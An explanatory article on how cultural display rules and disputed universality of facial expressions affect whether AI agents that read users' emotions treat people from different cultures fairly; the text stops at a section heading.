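# Cultural variation in emotional expression and the fairness of AI agents that read users' emotions

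## What does it mean for an AI agent to read a user's emotions?

An affect-aware agent is an AI system that estimates how its user feels and adjusts its replies or actions accordingly. It may use the user's face, voice, words, or a combination of these. Such systems belong to affective computing, a branch of computer science that has taken much of its theory from the psychology of emotion. It has also inherited a debate about how much of emotional expression all humans share and how much each culture teaches. Families, schools and workplaces teach people when to show a feeling and when to hide it, and these norms, which psychologists call display rules, differ from place to place. An agent that fits the habits of one population may therefore misread people from another. If it acts on the misreading, it treats some users worse only because they grew up with different habits.

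Suppose a customer is talking to her bank's voice-and-video assistant about a transfer that never arrived, and the assistant asks for the same reference number a third time. She is annoyed, but she smiles at the camera and says it's no trouble. Her annoyance is the felt emotion, which usually only she can report. Her smile and light tone are the display, the behaviour that a camera and microphone can record. If a stranger watches the recording and writes down "content", that judgement is the perceived emotion. The three often agree, but here they don't, and the assistant's only evidence is the display.

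In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked 27 MIT graduate students to try out a rigged web form. The screen showed a large timer and an invented claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The form rejected the date, rejected the "About Me" text as too short, and then gave the students puzzles to prove they were human, marking every answer wrong. Finally, it asked them to look into the camera and explain why they had been so slow. The students reported strong frustration, yet close to 90% of them smiled, even though they were alone in the room.

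Hoque and colleagues had also asked 15 employees of a large company to recall a frustrating experience and show it in their face and voice. Close to 90% of them did not smile, so acted frustration looked quite different from real frustration. The two groups were different people in different jobs, which weakens the comparison a little. The best program sorted the acted clips into frustration, delight and neutral with 88% accuracy, but the best result on the natural clips was 48%, where guessing would give about a third.

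Human observers also struggled. Ten people watched 34 silent clips of smiles and recognised about four in five of the delighted ones but only about half of the frustrated ones, which is what guessing would achieve. A program that tracked how each smile rose and fell over time got 92% right. The test was tiny, but it suggests that the smiles carried some trace of the feeling, more in their timing than in their shape. Hoque and colleagues attributed the frustrated smiles to politeness, or to a way of coping that accomplished students might share. The study did not compare cultures, but it found a mismatch between feeling and expression within a single university.

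### Who attaches the label, and what kind

Researchers need recordings labelled with emotions to build or test a system that reads emotion, and hired annotators usually supply the labels. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives practical reasons for this. Outside annotators are easier to get than self-reports, and several of them can rate the same moment, which evens out individual quirks. But their labels record perceived emotion, which may differ from what the person felt, because people don't show some feelings and social norms can distort how they show others.

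Agreement among annotators does not solve this problem, because they can consistently agree on labels that are wrong about the person. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts of text and image from 1,101 people, who stated which emotion the underlying event had caused and which one the post expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each tried to work out the author's answers. Readers matched one another with an F1 of 0.57 but matched the author with only 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false ones. Joy had the widest gap, with 0.82 between readers and 0.58 with the author. Taking the majority vote of the three readers barely helped (0.48). These scores measure how well readers identified the emotion that authors meant to express, so the match with felt emotion may be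 lower still, and the results may not apply to faces.

The judgement also depends on the observer. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a news photograph of a woman's contorted face; the uncropped picture shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. *Universality Reconsidered* (Gendron, 2018) goes further, proposing that people sort facial movements using emotion concepts learned from their own culture. If that is right, the label an annotator gives a face depends partly on the annotator's culture.

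Annotators usually record an emotion in one of two ways. The first is to choose from a list of named categories, most often the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Some lists have 27 or more. The second is to rate the emotion on continuous scales, normally valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated or excited the person is). For example, annoyance has low valence and middling arousal, while contentment has high valence and low arousal. Categories are easy to understand, but they force a choice that may not suit a mild or mixed everyday expression. Scales handle mild expressions better, but they put anger and fear close together because both are unpleasant and agitated, and an agent should treat an angry customer differently from a frightened one.

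*Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the scales work in practice. Its 73 participants watched 84 short clips of actors and rated each on nine-point scales of valence and arousal, once for the emotion in the clip and once for their own reaction. The paper calls the second rating "felt emotion", meaning the viewer's feeling rather than the actor's. The researchers then divided each scale into low, medium and high so that about a third of the ratings fell into each. This is sensible for training a classifier, but it means that "low valence" is low relative to these participants' ratings, which leaned towards the positive end. The choice between categories and scales may also matter across cultures. Gendron suggests that people everywhere may sort faces by pleasure and displeasure in similar ways, while a concept such as fear may not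 be shared by all cultures.

Researchers use action units to describe a face without naming an emotion. These units come from the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Each is a numbered, visible movement. For example, action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 6 raises the cheeks. A human coder or a program can record both without interpreting them. But many people treat the two together, known as a Duchenne smile, as a sign of real delight. Hoque and colleagues warn against this inference. They printed a set of such smiles, half of them from frustrated students, and cite earlier work in which preschool children produced the combination more often after failing than after succeeding.

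Action units therefore describe only the facial display, and any emotion read from it is an inference. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the problems with that inference at length. According to the review, the assumption that a face readily reveals an emotional state influences legal judgments, national security protocols, psychiatric diagnosis and commercial software.

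### Emotion classifiers and multimodal assistants

An emotion classifier only assigns emotion labels or scores to faces or speech. Hoque and colleagues tried simple programs on their acted and natural clips. Software tracked 22 points on the face, measured the distances between them in every frame, and scored the smile from 0 to 100. A speech program extracted pitch, loudness, pauses and rhythm. Averaging these measurements over each clip gave 40 numbers, and the classifier learned from labelled clips which patterns of numbers went with which state. Newer classifiers mostly learn their own features from the raw picture or sound, but they still output a label or score, which an auditor can store, count and compare with what people report.

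A multimodal assistant is a general-purpose model that converses with the user and takes in speech, images or video as well as text. If it picks up affect, it does so during the conversation. Older voice assistants had little chance to do this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes ChatGPT's original voice mode as a chain of three models that transcribed the speech, composed an answer and spoke it. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* acknowledges that such a chain ignored cues such as tone and pacing. Our bank customer's "it's no trouble" looks the same in a transcript whether she means it or is hiding her irritation. Newer assistants process the sound itself, including its prosody. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) lists pitch, loudness, timbre, speech rate and pauses, and notes that these cues can drastically alter the meaning of the words, as in sarcasm.

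Nobody need train such an assistant to recognise emotions for it to respond to them. *TASTE2* (2026) cites a speech model, ProsodyLM, in which sensitivity to these cues emerged from general training on prosody, without any instruction that pointed the model towards emotion. This makes assistants harder to audit than classifiers. There may be no label anywhere in the system, and the estimate may show only as a slightly different reply. (The EU AI Act's legal term, "emotion recognition system", turns on the use of biometric data and so cuts across this division.)

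### From signal to reply

Whatever kind of model it uses, an affect-aware agent repeatedly takes in a signal, estimates the user's emotion and adjusts its response.

The signal an AI agent receives is already less detailed than what a person across the table would get. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies that Google's interface for live conversation accepts sound at 16,000 samples a second and video at one still image a second. The frustrated smiles in the MIT experiment lasted about seven and a half seconds on average, so one of them would reach the model as seven or eight stills. Those stills might show the slow build-up of a smile, but not anything quicker.

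*Sympatheia* (Dindar, 2026) is an unusually transparent example of how an agent estimates emotion. This voice assistant infers affect from the user's speech and can also take it as an explicit pair of numbers, for valence and arousal, from a separate module that analyses the face, bodily signals or a text description. Part of its training data consists of emotionally neutral questions, each with several answers to suit different emotional states, so the model learns to choose its answer from the two numbers when the speech gives no clue. This helps if the numbers are right, but it can amplify a mistake if the face module has misclassified a polite smile as pleasure.

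An agent can change both the content and the delivery of its response. According to *TASTE2*, a user who sounds distressed warrants different words and a gentler tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) isolates this last step with 189 sentences whose wording is neutral. Speech software rendered each sentence in two contrasting emotions, and a model had to pick which of two replies suited the version it received. Both versions had the same transcript, so only the voice could indicate the right reply. The voices are synthetic, though, so the right answer depends on the emotion the researchers told the software to perform, not one that a speaker felt.

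If the assistant estimates that the bank customer is annoyed, it might apologise and pass her to a member of staff. If it estimates that she is pleased, it carries on briskly and perhaps asks for the number a fourth time. She may well respond with another polite smile, which becomes the assistant's next signal and seems to confirm its error.

Several companies sell agents of this kind and advertise them for situations like the customer's. Google offers developers a feature named "Affective dialog", which the newest model on its list, gemini-3.8-live, supports. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, a model with the feature turned on tries to respond to the user's "tone of voice and emotional expressions", though it is unclear whether this includes facial expressions on video. In Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) write that this earlier model recognises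 pitch and pace better than its predecessor and adjusts better to frustration or confusion. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) promises that GPT‑Realtime‑2 can speak "empathetically when a user is frustrated". Hume AI, which specialises in emotionally responsive voices, advertises an interface that recognises frustration, excitement, hesitation and 48 other expressions in speech and answers in a fitting tone.

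All of these makers mention frustration, the state in which the MIT students smiled. The announcements from Google and OpenAI give test scores for reasoning, instruction following and the use of software tools, but neither gives a figure for how often the model judges a user's mood correctly, in any country. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑Live, the model that now runs ChatGPT's voice mode, does not claim that the model reads emotion, although more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features.

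Researchers have begun to test the commercial systems in realistic settings. Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026) had 394 people contact a bank's voice assistant, built on Hume's interface, about a missing $500 transfer. They varied whether the assistant was empathic and whether the interaction went wrong. However, the participants were playing customers and had lost no money, and the MIT result is a reason for caution in assuming that acted frustration sounds like real frustration.

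### What "culture" stands for

Psychologists use "culture" to mean roughly the habits, norms and meanings that a group shares and passes on. No dataset records these directly, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the country where they recruited participants, or the participants' first language, ethnic group or self-described culture. These measures can classify the same person differently. A woman who moved from Seoul to Toronto at age six counts as Canadian by residence and Korean by first language, and she might describe herself as either or both.

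Each stand-in for culture is also mixed up with other factors. A comparison of two countries also compares incomes, schooling and, often, recording equipment. A voice agent can pick up a user's language without collecting extra data, but language is a crude guide to culture because English speakers in Lagos, Manila and Glasgow learned different manners. Wu and Ding report that Google's Search Live, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, reaches more than 200 countries and territories. It has far fewer language settings than that, although its users have many more than 200 sets of local habits.

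Race in datasets of faces is usually perceived race, a category that an observer or another program assigned to a photograph based on appearance. As with perceived emotion, the person in the picture had no say in the label. The label carries no information about upbringing. Two men whom an annotator marks as Black may have grown up in Atlanta and Accra, with quite different ideas about when to smile at a stranger.

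Measuring an expression and inferring an emotion from it produce different errors. Suppose a classifier scores the same smile as happier on a light-skinned face than on a dark-skinned one. Because the smile is the same, the fault lies in the software or its training data. Now suppose that annoyed customers in one country smile and annoyed customers in another frown. A classifier could measure every smile and frown perfectly, on skin of every colour, and still misread the first country's customers. An audit that compares scores across perceived racial groups can find the first fault, but finding the second requires asking the customers how they felt.

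## What are display rules, and how much do they differ between cultures?

Ekman and Friesen introduced the term "display rule" in 1969. A display rule covers when, to whom and how strongly to show an emotion. It governs only how people show the emotion, so two people who feel the same can follow opposite rules. Children know and use display rules from as young as six, according to *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022).

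The psychologist David Matsumoto, in *Culture and Emotional Expression*, lists six things a person can do with an emotion. She can show it as she feels it. She can show less than she feels, as when she reads her own good exam result beside a friend who has failed, or more, as when she beams over a dull present. She can neutralise it and show nothing, as a poker player does with a good hand. She can mask it with a different expression, as the bank customer did when she smiled through her annoyance. Or she can qualify it by adding a second expression that modifies the first, as when a teacher frowns at a pupil but smiles slightly to let him know she isn't very cross. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* (Dzokoto, Osei-Tutu and colleagues, 2018) adds fabrication to the list.

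These habits mislead an observer to different degrees. Toned-down annoyance still looks like annoyance, only milder. Someone who keeps a neutral face appears to feel nothing, and someone who masks an emotion appears to feel a different one.

### Friesen's film experiment

In 1972 Friesen reported the experiment that made display rules famous. He secretly recorded the faces of 50 Japanese and American undergraduates as they watched neutral films and then very unpleasant ones, including footage of sinus surgery and bodily mutilation. When the students watched alone, the two groups reacted much alike. Ekman coded the facial movements, sorted them into emotions and found a correlation of 0.88 between how often the Americans and the Japanese showed each one. This means that the expressions common in one group were also common in the other, though the two groups may not have made them equally often.

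Later an experimenter joined the students in the room. The Japanese students now smiled more than the Americans. According to the summary in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026), the Americans kept the same expressions as before. Matsumoto's explanation is that the Japanese students had a rule to mask negative feelings in front of someone of higher status, and the Americans did not.

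The psychologist Alan Fridlund disputed this reading. He regards facial expressions as signals to other people, not readouts of an inner state. On his account, a student alone in a laboratory still has an audience in mind, so the expressions people make alone are no more genuine than those they make in company. The Japanese students may have smiled to be polite to the person who had walked in, not to hide a feeling. The historian Ruth Leys has since taken up his criticism. The experiment can't settle the dispute, because the smile fits both accounts. But the frustrated MIT students who smiled at a web form in an empty room give some support to Fridlund's view that people keep their social expressions when they are alone.

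The design also had more obvious weaknesses. The session with the experimenter present always came second, after the students had already watched such films once, so fading shock could account for part of the change. Friesen compared two nationalities without measuring what his students believed about hiding their feelings.

In *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression*, Matsumoto and Kupperbusch used a questionnaire to sort participants into those with a more individualist outlook and those with a more collectivist one. Everyone watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone, then watched them again either alone or with an experimenter, which separates the effect of company from the effect of repetition. In front of the experimenter, the collectivist-minded participants masked their negative feelings and the individualist-minded ones did not. The collectivist-minded participants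 also masked their positive feelings, which suggests a rule against showing much emotion of any kind to a superior.

Some display rules may hold everywhere. Matsumoto and a colleague photographed 84 judo competitors from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics in Athens. None of the silver medallists smiled when they lost the final, but 54 of the 56 athletes at the medal ceremonies smiled when they received their medals. The researchers found no difference between North America and Western Europe, East Asia and the rest of the world. They pooled countries into these three groups because most sent only a few competitors, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. A later analysis of the same athletes, summarised by Gallant and colleagues, found that their first reactions were alike, but within a few seconds those from collectivist countries masked their emotions more and those from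 individualist countries expressed them more.

### A questionnaire in 32 countries

Filming and coding faces is slow, and most of the evidence covering many countries comes from questionnaires. The standard one is the Display Rule Assessment Inventory, which Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge*. Respondents say what someone who feels a particular emotion towards a particular person should do, with options that include expressing the emotion, showing less or more than they feel, qualifying it and masking it.

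Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2008) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries for *Mapping expressive differences around the world*. Across all the countries, respondents generally endorsed some control over emotion and thought it right to show more emotion to an in-group, such as family and friends, than to an out-group, such as colleagues and acquaintances.

Respondents in more individualist countries tended to endorse more emotional expression overall. Canada, the United States and Australia were towards the expressive end, and Indonesia and Hong Kong towards the reserved end. An individualist culture puts a person's own goals first, while a collectivist culture puts the group's first. Researchers usually take national scores for individualism from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede.

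Calling collectivist cultures "reserved" is too simple, because their display rules depend on who is watching. *Emotion displays in media*, a comparison of children's storybooks, reports that respondents to the 2008 survey in individualist countries favoured showing negative emotions more strongly to family and friends than to outsiders. Respondents in more collectivist countries favoured the reverse, most clearly for anger, contempt and disgust. The usual explanation is that open anger threatens group cohesion, which matters more where people depend on the group more. Matsumoto (1990) had proposed a theory of this kind in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, adding that cultures also differ in how much deference they expect towards superiors.

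Studies of children show a similar pattern. Indian, Korean and Iranian children hide anger more from their parents than from their peers, while American and Dutch children do the reverse. *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts* also found that Iranian children concealed their emotions from peers less often than Dutch children did. An observer who saw both groups only with their peers would conclude that the Iranian children were more open.

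The 2008 study did not cover machines, so it is unclear which of these rules people apply to an AI agent. A bank's assistant is closer to an acquaintance than to a relative, and if customers treat it that way, an annoyed customer from a collectivist country might be franker with it than with her own family. If customers treat it as the voice of a powerful institution, she might hide her annoyance behind a smile, as Friesen's experiment suggests.

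### Migration, and the emotions that people value

Migration history, as well as individualism, might explain the differences in the survey. In 2015 Magdalena Rychlowska and colleagues compared the 32-country data with the number of countries from which each nation's present population has come over the past 500 years. Nations with more diverse origins had norms that favoured more expression. The proposed reason is that people who share neither a language nor customs with their neighbours need to make their feelings and intentions obvious. The finding concerns norms, because it rests on the same questionnaire. With only 32 countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of migration history from those of wealth, language and other factors that go with it.

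The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes ideal affect, the emotions people want to feel, from actual affect, the emotions they usually feel. Matsumoto and Wilson describe her 2006 study, in which European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and other energetic pleasant states more than Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong participants valued calm more. Cultural values predicted what people wanted to feel, whereas temperament better predicted what they actually felt.

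Someone with a quiet face may therefore be as happy as she wants to be. The Asian Americans in the study had ideals like those of the European Americans, so a program that guessed their ideals from their appearance would have put many of them in the wrong group.

Valuing an emotion can also create pressure to show it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports research in which people in individualist countries conformed more closely to their society's norms about emotion than people in collectivist countries did. The researchers suggest that people may face more pressure to be happy in countries that value happiness and focus closely on individual feelings. If so, display rules might shape smiling in the United States as much as in Japan.

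### How often people show what they feel

The surveys described so far record what people think one should do, which may not be what they do. Yeung, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions*, make this criticism of the 2008 survey and measure something closer to behaviour. In their data, 12,549 people in 48 nations rated how often they felt each of 30 emotions and how often they expressed it, on a nine-point scale from "never" to "all the time". A second study asked 19,690 people in 65 nations about eight emotions.

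People almost everywhere showed negative emotions less often than they felt them. The table gives the gap in seven of the 48 nations as a standardised difference. A minus sign means that people showed the emotions less often than they felt them. A gap of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Nation | Negative emotions | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | −0.13 | +0.12 |
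| Italy | −0.16 | +0.21 |
| United States | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| Japan | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| China | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| Netherlands | −1.04 | −0.55 |
| Switzerland | −1.16 | −0.54 |
| Average of 48 nations | −0.60 | −0.24 |

These numbers fit poorly with the familiar contrast between an expressive West and a reserved East. Japan and the United States hardly differ on negative emotions, which Friesen's Japanese students seemed to hide. Japanese respondents showed positive emotions less often than they felt them, while Americans showed them about as often as they felt them. The questions didn't specify an audience, however, so the results don't contradict Friesen. A person can be as open about negative emotions as an American in general and still hide them behind a smile when an experimenter is present.

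Neither individualism nor the diversity of a nation's migration history significantly predicted the gap for either kind of emotion. Three measures of social development did: how much people trust one another, how well the government works, and the United Nations index of income, schooling and life expectancy. The higher a nation scored, the more its people under-expressed negative emotions. Each measure accounted for about a quarter of the variation between nations in the first study and 14% to 22% in the second. Yeung and colleagues suggest that people who can rely on institutions have less need to signal distress. For example, if an office treats them badly, they can file a complaint instead of getting angry at the staff.

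That explanation is plausible but untested, because the study is correlational. The study also can't show whether people hold back an emotion or calm themselves before they feel a need to express it. The ratings are still self-reports from memory, so norms can bias them. A respondent who believes that a decent person keeps her temper may remember keeping hers more often than she did. But the gap between felt and displayed emotion is what matters for an affect-aware agent, and Yeung and colleagues come closer to measuring it than the 2008 survey does.

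Other evidence suggests that cultural values may still matter. *Multinational Study of Cultural Display Rules* compared 23 countries and found more suppression of emotion in those that emphasise social order and hierarchy. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of the expressions that people actually produce and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely alike across cultures but vary in strength and frequency. The largest of these studies covered 740,984 adults in 12 countries who watched commercials on video. Viewers in more individualist countries furrowed their brows more, but we can't tell from this alone whether the other viewers hid their irritation or just minded the commercials less.

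### Differences within a country

A national average is a poor guide to one person if people in the nation differ widely, as they appear to in the data from Yeung and colleagues. For negative emotions, the average gap between feeling and showing was about 0.4 points on the nine-point scale, and national averages typically differed from that by about 0.15 points. If the published effect sizes follow the usual method for paired ratings, individuals typically differed from their own national average by about 0.7 points. By a rough estimate from the squares of these two numbers, differences between nations make up about 5% of the total variation. In an older multi-country survey, where people rated their own emotional reactions, most of the variation was also among individuals in the same country.

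Yeung and colleagues also report that about 92% of the variation among the national averages reflects real differences between nations rather than sampling noise. This figure doesn't measure how much culture explains.

Countries at the extremes still differ substantially, despite the 5% share. On the same assumption about the effect sizes, and if individual gaps follow a bell curve, about 88% of the Swiss respondents and about 55% of the Ghanaians showed negative emotions less often than they felt them. The figure is close to 71% for both Japan and the United States. Knowing a user's country would therefore help to interpret their calm face when comparing some countries but not others.

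Countries with similar averages can also have different rules. Yeung and colleagues attribute Italy's small gap to a culture that welcomes open displays of emotion, and Ghana's to norms that match the display to the occasion and the person's role. Dzokoto and colleagues studied such norms through the proverbs of the Akan, one of Ghana's peoples. These proverbs discourage showy pride, for example, while showing shame can be a proper sign of social awareness.

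Some of the most informative comparisons are between groups within a single country. In one experiment, 50 Hmong American and 48 European American students relived moments of happiness, pride and love. (The Hmong are a people from the highlands of China and Southeast Asia.) According to a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, both groups reported feeling these emotions equally strongly, but the European Americans smiled more often and more intensely. According to Gallant and colleagues, the groups differed only for happiness, and only in smiles without raised cheeks. In both accounts, students of the same nationality who reported the same feelings expressed them differently.

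Another study in their review helps separate upbringing from ancestry. It compared 163 three-year-old girls, among them Chinese girls in China and girls adopted from China by American families. The adopted girls made more disgusted faces than the girls in China when they saw unpleasant pictures or smelled vinegar, though an annotator would probably label both groups "East Asian".

Most of the survey evidence leaves out much of each country's population. In the first study by Yeung and colleagues, students made up 93% of the average national sample, and the average age was about 25. Older people have had longer to absorb their society's rules, and may follow them more closely or follow an earlier set. The national figures are therefore best read as describing young, educated people, a much narrower group than a bank's customers.

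## Do the same faces mean the same emotions everywhere?

Display rules govern whether and how strongly people show a feeling, but not whether an expression means the same thing everywhere. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether it does. They have often confused the question of whether people everywhere see the same emotion in a scowl with the question of whether scowling people are actually angry.

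### The case for universal expressions

Ekman's theory, which psychologists call basic emotion theory, holds that each of his six emotions evolved with its own facial signal. The early evidence came from researchers showing people photographs of posed faces and asking them to pick the best match from a list of emotion words. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and a prominent critic of the theory, writes that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time and people in eastern cultures less often.

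If students in Boston and Tokyo agree, it may be because both have seen Hollywood films. So in the late 1960s Ekman and Friesen went to the highlands of Papua New Guinea to work with the Fore, who had had little contact with the outside world. Because the Fore could not read a list of words, an interpreter told each participant a short story, such as "He is looking at something which smells bad", and the participant pointed to one of two or three photographs. The Fore mostly picked the face Americans would have picked. Ekman also asked villagers to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. American participants recognised the resulting expressions with high accuracy, as Gallant and colleagues recount.

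This result would be strange if faces were linked to emotions purely by convention, as words mostly are to their meanings. An American who had never heard the Fore language could not pick out its word for grief.

The theory is also narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. In a reply to Barrett on the Paul Ekman Group's website, Ekman and the psychologist Dacher Keltner point out that Darwin thought only a specific set of expressions was universal. According to Scientific American, researchers in Ekman's camp accept that real expressions can vary considerably around the standard ones. Display rules do not count against the theory either, because a person can have an evolved signal and a learned habit of hiding it.

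Some of the supporting evidence comes from the critics' own review, in which Barrett and colleagues describe a study of students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. The students posed the faces they believed they made for 22 emotions. Together with a similar study in Canada and Gabon, this study gave moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, fear and surprise, weaker evidence for happiness, and weaker evidence still for disgust and sadness.

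### Six million videos

Posed faces are weak evidence of how people react in daily life, for example to weddings and football matches. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to analyse about six million public videos from 144 countries and test whether the same kinds of expression occur in the same kinds of situation in different parts of the world.

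English speakers in India supplied the training labels, making 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips of one to three seconds each, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the raters received no training, examples or definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person sees an expression. A neural network then learned to predict the raters' labels from facial movements. The researchers kept 16 of the original 28 labels, including amusement, awe, triumph, pain and doubt.

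A second network used the title, description and picture to sort three million of the videos into 653 contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and weightlifting. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression went with each context, giving more than 10,000 associations per region. These associations were 70% preserved across regions. Expressions labelled "amusement" went with practical jokes, "awe" with fireworks and "triumph" with sport.

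The context network could see faces in the videos, so it might have used a grin to identify a party. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only text to work out the context. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker. Geography mattered a little, as Africa was more similar to the Middle East than to India. But regions were often more similar to the worldwide average than to any neighbour.

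In the commentary *Nature* published with the paper, Barrett called the use of video and context a step forward but objected to the labels. The raters all came from one culture and region, and they had to choose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". A network trained on their answers learns their beliefs about faces, and she warned that it would be premature to judge people on such results.

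Her objection weakens some conclusions more than others. Suppose the Indian raters call a certain open-mouthed yell "triumph". The network will then label that yell "triumph" in Brazil and Norway too, whatever Brazilians and Norwegians would call it. The finding that the yell is common at sporting events in both countries would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the label. But the study can't show that local viewers see triumph in the yell, or that the person yelling feels it. Cowen agreed that the method doesn't reveal what anyone feels, and added that the same expression might go with better experiences in some cultures than in others.

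The design may also have favoured agreement. The researchers chose the 16 expressions on which their network performed best, and an expression peculiar to one region would have been less likely to make that list if raters elsewhere didn't recognise it. The people in the videos could also have picked up expressions such as goal celebrations from television, a problem Ekman and Friesen went to New Guinea to avoid.

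Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) addressed the labelling problem in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They recruited 5,833 people in six countries to copy the expressions in 4,659 photographs and to rate each one, in their own language, against 48 emotions and mental states. This produced 423,193 new pictures of faces with local labels. They then trained a neural network to predict the local meaning from facial movement while ignoring the person's looks and surroundings. Using the network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. Of these, 21 showed strong evidence of being universal, and the rest varied to different degrees between cultures.

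This is better evidence for shared meanings than the video study offers, because people in each country interpreted the faces themselves, although they worked from the researchers' list of emotions. The first affiliation listed on the paper is Hume AI, a company that sells software for reading expressions and gains if expressions mean the same thing in every market. Readers should consider that interest when weighing the result, although it doesn't make the result wrong.

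### What happens without the list

In 1994 the psychologist James Russell published the best-known critique of the evidence for universality. He argued that the standard experiment pushes people towards agreement by showing selected, posed expressions, having each person judge all of them, and offering a short list of answers. When researchers changed these features, support for universality weakened. Russell still thought that faces and emotions were probably linked, but loosely and in ways that might vary with culture.

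The Fore experiment shows how the list problem works. Suppose a participant hears the story about the bad smell and has to choose between a smile, a pout and a wrinkled nose. If he knows only that smiles are pleasant, he can rule out the smile and will be right half the time, instead of a third of the time by guessing blindly. If he knows that people wrinkle their noses at smells, he will be right every time without connecting the face to an emotion.

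In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) counted only six earlier published experiments comparing Westerners with people from remote cultures. The four that gave participants a story or emotion word produced strong evidence of universality, but the two that let people describe the faces freely did not.

Gendron and colleagues, including Barrett, then varied this feature deliberately. They worked with the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northwestern Namibia, and with visitors to the Boston Museum of Science. The 36 photographs showed six African American models, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Participants sorted them into piles so that the people in each pile felt the same emotion. Half the participants heard the six labels in their own language, with regular reminders,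 and the other half heard none.

Without the words, the Americans made fairly clean piles for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. The Himba separated out the smiling, wide-eyed and neutral faces and mixed the rest. When describing their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words such as "sadness", while the Himba used 0.8 and more often named actions such as laughing or looking at something.

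With the words, the Americans' piles matched the six expected categories. The Himba's piles changed only slightly, and only the smiling and wide-eyed faces still had their own piles. Gendron and colleagues concluded that people need emotion concepts to see distinct emotions in a face. They also suggested that the Himba might have grouped the smiling faces because they were the only pleasant ones, and the wide-eyed faces because they looked the most agitated.

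The sorting test has its own bias. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, argues that matching faces to words is weak evidence for universality because the experimenter teaches the categories. Unguided sorting is equally weak evidence against it, because people can sort faces in many sensible ways and may ignore a distinction they could easily make. The Himba at least knew to sort by feeling, but a person who describes a face as "laughing" may also know that laughing people tend to be happy.

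*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two later studies among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, which again found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

### A gasp that means a threat

The finding that is hardest for basic emotion theory to explain concerns the wide-eyed gasp that Western textbooks label "fear". *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people live by gardening and fishing. The researchers, who spoke the local language, said an emotion word to 36 adolescents and asked them to point to the matching face among six. The participants could also answer that the right face was missing or that they didn't know.

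All of the adolescents chose the smile for happiness. Fewer matched Western expectations for the other emotions: 53% chose the pout for sadness, 39% the gasp for fear, 22% the scrunched nose for disgust and only 6% the scowl for anger. Most (56%) chose the gasp for anger instead. Another 36 adolescents matched faces to social motives rather than emotions, and 69% of them chose the gasp as the face of someone making a threat.

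The result surprised the team, so they tested it again with 58 new Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish ones. To avoid having to translate emotion words, they told a story in which someone was about to attack and offered four faces to choose from. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, while the Spanish adolescents most often chose the scowling one, at 47%. The difference appeared in both sexes, and Trobrianders on two distant islands gave nearly identical answers.

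The team acknowledged that they had used only a few still photographs of white faces and that adults might answer differently. They also noted that people might confuse the gasp and the scowl because both look unpleasant and agitated. But this confusion should have affected the Spaniards too, and they rarely chose the gasp. The gasp resembles the faces that Maori performers make in the haka to intimidate an audience.

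People in richer countries also disagree about the fear expression. A textbook from Penn State describes a 1989 study by Matsumoto and Ekman in which 71% of Americans but only 31% of Japanese identified photographs of fear correctly. Half of the Japanese saw surprise. Annotators in Japan could therefore agree on a label that annotators in the United States would reject, even if both groups worked carefully.

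### The faces people expect

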